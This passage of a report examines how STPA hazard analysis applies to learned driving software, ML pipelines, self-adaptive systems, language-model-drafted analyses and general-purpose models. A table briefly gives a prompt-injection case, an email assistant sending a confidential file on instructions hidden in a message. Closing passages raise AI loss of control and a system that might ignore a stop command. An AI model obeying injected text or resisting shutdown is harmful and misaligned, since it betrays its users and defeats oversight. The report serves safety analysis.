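Real incidents avoid that problem. To remove the bias in the fertiliser study, researchers could choose incidents from plants that had used neither HAZOP nor STPA beforehand. Several expert teams for each method would analyse the original designs without being told about the incidents, and judges would score the results without knowing which method produced them. With enough incidents, this would show which method finds more of the causes that matter in practice, and whether different teams find the same ones. The test would still cover only hazards that had already led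 to an incident.

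## Applying the analysis to machine-learned and general-purpose systems

After the San Francisco accident, investigators could identify the rule that made Cruise's taxi pull over after a side impact, and the stored value that recorded the wrong location for the impact. Software trained to drive directly from camera images may contain neither. Its developers choose the training data and the objective, and training then adjusts millions of numbers until the car drives acceptably. This process produces no written rule for when the car should pull over and no stored pedestrian position that investigators can look up.

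Suppose the taxi company replaces its planner with a neural network of this kind. Much of its existing STPA analysis still applies:

| STPA step | What carries over | What becomes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Losses and hazards | A moving taxi with a person beneath it is dangerous whatever software is driving | Little, as long as the system has one purpose |
| Control structure | The taxi still has brakes, cameras and remote staff | Engineers can give the planner a responsibility on paper, but can only train and test the network to carry it out |
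| Unsafe control actions | The planner must still not pull over when a person is beneath the taxi | The network may output only steering and braking, with no separate "pull over" command |
| Loss scenarios | Sensors can still miss things, and tyres can still slide | Nobody can read the network's process model or its rule for choosing commands, and retraining may change both |

The fourth step of STPA is the hardest to apply to a learned controller, because analysts must explain why the controller would give an unsafe command. They can still compare what the cameras recorded with what the planner commanded, which helps distinguish a sensor problem from a bad decision. They can also add safeguards that don't depend on the explanation, such as a short conventional program between the network and the wheels that keeps a taxi still after a collision.

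In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) argue that STPA can still be used on opaque software, because the method already covers people. Nobody can read a pilot's mental model either, people sometimes deceive, and a chief executive controls an organisation that knows far more than any one person. Barrett and colleagues accept that the comparison has limits. For example, software can act much faster than the people supervising it, which makes late commands a bigger problem. Investigators can also question a person, although the operator's account in the Tempe crash did not match the tablet's data. With a neural network, the nearest equivalent is to change its inputs and see what it does.

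### Testing a controller that nobody can read

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) built a version of STPA around such tests. They used reinforcement learning to train a simulated drone to deliver a package in a forest, with one network handling everything from take-off to landing. They could not divide the network into parts, so they divided the mission into flying to a point, avoiding obstacles, and landing. They then treated "avoid the obstacle" as a command and asked when it would be unsafe, for instance if the drone began to turn too late.

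To find causes, they changed the conditions and recorded what happened. With one tree in the way, the drone's success rate fell as the wind rose:

| Wind speed (metres per second) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

Replacing the single tree with a cluster of three, in still air, reduced the rate to 90%.

The most useful finding was that in still air the drone got past the tree all 20 times but sometimes came closer to it than the required minimum of 0.25 metres. A developer who counted only successful flights would have missed this. The analysts noticed because they had written the minimum distance down as a constraint in the first step.

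Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to use in conditions close to those it was trained in, with wind of up to 4.5 metres per second. This seems too favourable, because the drone broke the distance constraint even without wind, and 20 successes in a row are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 14%. They planned to train the drone further in wind and penalise it for flying too close, but have not yet published the results.

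The tests also cover only the disturbances that someone chose, such as wind, fog, moving obstacles, sensor noise and slow motors. A cable strung between two trees would appear only if someone added it to the simulator. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss rare cases, and that it finds correlations between conditions and failures without explaining the network's decisions.

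### Analysing how people build the model

People make many decisions before a network gives its first command, and analysts can examine those decisions with ordinary STPA. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) did this in *From Silos to Systems* for three systems: an alarm that predicts blood infections in premature babies, a program that learns how much insulin to give a diabetic patient, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They drew three control structures for each system, most of which covered data collection, model development or model use.

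In the data diagram for the infection alarm, the controllers are the teams that collect and process hospital records, and they control the dataset. One unsafe control action is selecting variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of infection. A model trained on these variables could score well by detecting that suspicion, but give no warning before the doctor suspected an infection. An analyst who examined only the finished alarm might see its good test score and miss this problem.

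To draw the diagrams, Rismani and colleagues also had to decide who controls whom. The alarm is a command if the hospital requires doctors to act on it, and feedback if they may ignore it. A recurring cause of trouble was a missing link between the people who assembled a dataset and those who later trained a model on it.

Rismani and colleagues found that STPA needed different losses but little change to its steps. They listed six losses for the image generators, including lost creativity and lost diversity, and none was an injury. They recommend taking losses from published lists of AI harms and from the communities affected, since engineers are unlikely to think of them all. They also found that it is hard to draw a useful boundary around the model itself in the diagrams, because developers control its data and design but not what it learns.

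The evidence that the approach works is thin. It consists mainly of the researchers' experience with the three analyses and comments from four graduate students who tried a draft of their guideline. The researchers did not test whether the approach finds more hazards than another method.

### Systems that change in use

Some systems change their own behaviour while running. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, treat such a system as two controllers, one that does the work and another above it that adjusts the first. An adjustment is then a command, and analysts can ask when it would be unsafe. They sort adjustments into four types. The taxi examples here are new:

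| Type | What the system may change | Taxi example | What analysts should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing that affects safety | Compresses its logs differently | Whether monitoring slows down a critical task |
| I | Selects from settings that are safe in all conditions | Switches between two braking settings, both safe on any road | Whether it could apply a setting that is not on the approved list |
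| II | Selects from settings that are safe only in some conditions | Uses a dry-road setting when the road is dry | Whether its information about conditions is wrong or out of date |
| III | Creates settings that nobody could approve in advance | Works out a new braking setting on the road | Also, whether a safe fallback could come too late |

Diemert and Weber applied this to three systems and found 8 unsafe control actions for a water heater, 29 for a network of wireless sensors and 45 for an underwater robot. In one scenario, a sensor on the robot slows down. The software that adjusts the robot has an inaccurate model of how speed affects the sensor, so it chooses too high a speed and the robot records bad data. Diemert and Weber wrote only one or two scenarios for each unsafe control action because there were so many possible ones. They did not test whether other analysts would get the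 same results, or whether their version finds more than standard STPA.

Their method assumes that the adjusting software has separate parts for monitoring, analysing, planning and acting. A network that learns continuously may not have these parts. But a company's staff do these jobs when they retrain a model and release the new version, so the same questions apply to them. A retrained model belongs to type III, because nobody can approve its behaviour before it exists. After Waymo's August 2025 release, some cars drove past stopped school buses, which shows why the diagram should include "release" as a command that can be unsafe.

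### Language models as analysts

All of this adds work to a method that is already slow. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) propose that developers of everyday software use a language model to do much of the analysis. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help analyze an assistant that recommends hiking trails, listing 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. Going from losses to hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

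The trail assistant had few safeguards to analyse, so Hong and colleagues used the hazards to design some. The model generated 10 to 15 safeguards for each hazard they explored, and they pursued three hazards: poor personalisation, a lack of monitoring, and no way for users to withdraw consent. They then repeated the analysis on the new safeguards, checking them for unsafe control actions, which was the most convincing part of the exercise. They found that nothing ensured that anyone looked at their monitoring dashboard, or kept looking after many false alarms, so they added automatic alerts, a process for reducing false alarms and a monthly check on the operator.

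The list itself is less convincing. One of the 50 hazards is that the system lacks a central dashboard, which is a missing solution rather than a dangerous state. Another combines recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas, which endangers wildlife, with recommending trails in hazardous conditions, which endangers walkers. A weather warning would prevent only the second.

#### How many drafts are correct

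Early attempts to use large language models for hazard analysis gave poor results. *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), also by Diemert and Weber, had a model draft unsafe control actions and scenarios for a simple water heater, and two experienced analysts judged them. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than half were correct. It also reports that *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), which tested ChatGPT, found its results unreliable without human intervention. In *Using ChatGPT to do STPA* (2024), Thomas gave ChatGPT the handbook and asked it to analyse a satellite. At the time, he could find no careful study of what such tools do well or badly.

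Raeisdanaei and colleagues got better results by giving GPT-4o more context. People wrote the losses and hazards and drew the control structure, then gave the model all of this, including an image of the diagram. Each prompt asked for 50 unsafe control actions or loss scenarios at once, so that the model could take into account those it had already written. They report high accuracy, but in their process an engineer still reviews the drafts, rejects the incorrect ones and adds others. The test case came from the *STPA Handbook*, which has been public since 2018, so GPT-4o may have seen the published analysis in training and could be less accurate on a new system. GPT-4o is also several generations old, and current models may well do better.

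Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, leave less to the model. Ordinary code creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply, so it cannot skip a type. Even so, the five models' averages for the same three systems ranged from 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system. In one model's analyses, the code recorded eight answers that had been cut short as "not applicable". The log records that they were cut short, but a reviewer who reads only the table could mistake an unanswered question for a safe command.

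Language models also make mistakes that human analysts rarely make, such as citing safety standards that do not exist, and more familiar ones, such as writing constraints too vague to test. Tetteh and colleagues wrote 21 rules against such errors and tried them on 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour. The average score rose from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. Their tool also checks each finished analysis and does not produce a version for distribution until the errors are fixed or an engineer gives a written reason to override the check.

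#### What the drafts leave out

A high share of correct entries does not show that a list is complete, since a model that drafted only one obvious unsafe control action would score 100%. Tetteh and colleagues came closest to testing for omissions when they had language models analyse the tool itself. They searched the results for the 21 rules and eight further principles, such as keeping a log of every call to the model. A strong pair of models covered 18 of the rules and all eight principles, while a weaker pair covered 12 rules and three principles.

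This suggests that stronger models miss less, but the instructions in both cases already contained the rules and principles. The models did not simply copy them, since analyses of a car's emergency brakes under the same instructions almost never mentioned the eight principles. However, the weaker pair covered six of the eight principles without being given them and only three with them, so counting matched phrases is evidently a poor measure of what a model can discover.

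There is little evidence on whether language models find hazards that experts missed. Hong and colleagues write that the process turned up many hazards they would not have anticipated, such as sending walkers into ecologically sensitive areas. A park ranger would probably have identified that hazard immediately, so the example does not show that a model can find hazards that are new to everyone. The model did give software developers knowledge from another field, which is valuable because a taxi company's engineers have the same difficulty anticipating what a fire crew would.

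A fair test of whether a language model can anticipate hazards would use accidents that happened after its training ended, because its training data probably includes accounts of earlier ones, such as the Mars Polar Lander crash. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two lists of hazards to estimate how many both missed. It would not help much with lists from two models, because models trained on similar text are likely to miss the same hazards.

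People still have to review what the models draft. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. At five minutes each, reading those 400 entries would take about 33 hours. Hong and colleagues worry that developers will rely on the model too much, and that those without safety training will do a more superficial analysis. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues had a language model draft loss scenarios and a separate instance group them into general types. They treat the results as candidates and warn that the model's suggestions can skew which scenarios people consider.

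### Models with no fixed purpose

A self-driving taxi has a few commands and operates in one city on a known set of roads. The developer of a general-purpose language model cannot list who will use it, what tasks they will give it or where they will use it. A model that can write and run programs has, in effect, an unlimited number of commands.

The case for using STPA anyway is that any deployed model has control loops around it, in which people train, test, release and restrict the model and can withdraw it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the release process for a language model as an example of nested control loops. Carlucci and colleagues found that STPA needed little adaptation for the most advanced AI systems. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) concludes that structured analysis can identify causal factors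 that unstructured analysis may miss.

The four types also work well once someone has given a model a particular tool. For an assistant that can send email, the unsafe control actions for "send" might include:

| Type | Unsafe control action for "send" |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The assistant does not send a cancellation on the last day it would count |
| Provided | The assistant sends a confidential file when the request came from text hidden in an incoming message |
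| Too early, too late, wrong order | The assistant sends a contract before the user has approved the final wording |
| Stopped too soon, applied too long | The assistant keeps sending reminders after the recipient has replied |

An analyst who tried the same with "answer a question" would have to consider everything a user might ask and everything they might do with the answer.

The objection is that the list soon becomes too long to use. Hong and colleagues found that their analysis could quickly become "unmanageable" even for one small application, partly because they included minor losses such as a lack of personalisation. But even their merged list of 50 is several times longer than the seven to ten hazards that Leveson and Thomas recommend. Language models make it easy to extend such a list but do much less to reduce the time people need to read it.

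In the figures from Raeisdanaei and colleagues, each command produces up to four unsafe control actions and 16 scenarios, so the work grows in proportion to the number of commands. This is slower than the exponential growth in entries that they say could occur. The number of contexts is a greater problem because it multiplies with every new variable, and a general-purpose model has no natural limit on its variables.

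Analysts can keep the diagram small by leaving out detail. Carlucci and colleagues did so because a full model would have been too dense for their purpose, and they call their results exploratory. They also expect that other analysts would draw different diagrams and find different hazards. They did not rank their hazards because the data needed to judge their likelihood or severity are not public. A company could use its own incident records to rank hazards. Without some ranking, a long list gives engineers little idea where to start.

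The two sides are mostly describing different parts of the system. A company that builds one product on a general-purpose model knows its users and tools, and can analyse the product much as it would a taxi. The developer of the underlying model can analyse its own few commands and word them broadly. For example, "The company does not withdraw a version when people report serious harm from it" covers harms that nobody has predicted. This approach works only if the reports arrive, including from people who never use the product, and someone recognises them as reports of harm. Neither analysis covers everything the model might do for its users, and the objection about length is sound there.

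Barrett and colleagues list several cases that their work does not yet cover, including groups of AI agents, systems that modify their own training, and systems with no single controller. They leave open whether the approach would work for AI far more advanced than today's. They suggest that even if such a system could not be controlled at all, modelling it might still help by showing its designers that they should not build it. The diagram alone could not show that the system was uncontrollable, because the arrow for a "stop" command would be the same whether or not the system would obey it. Analysts would need other evidence that the command works.
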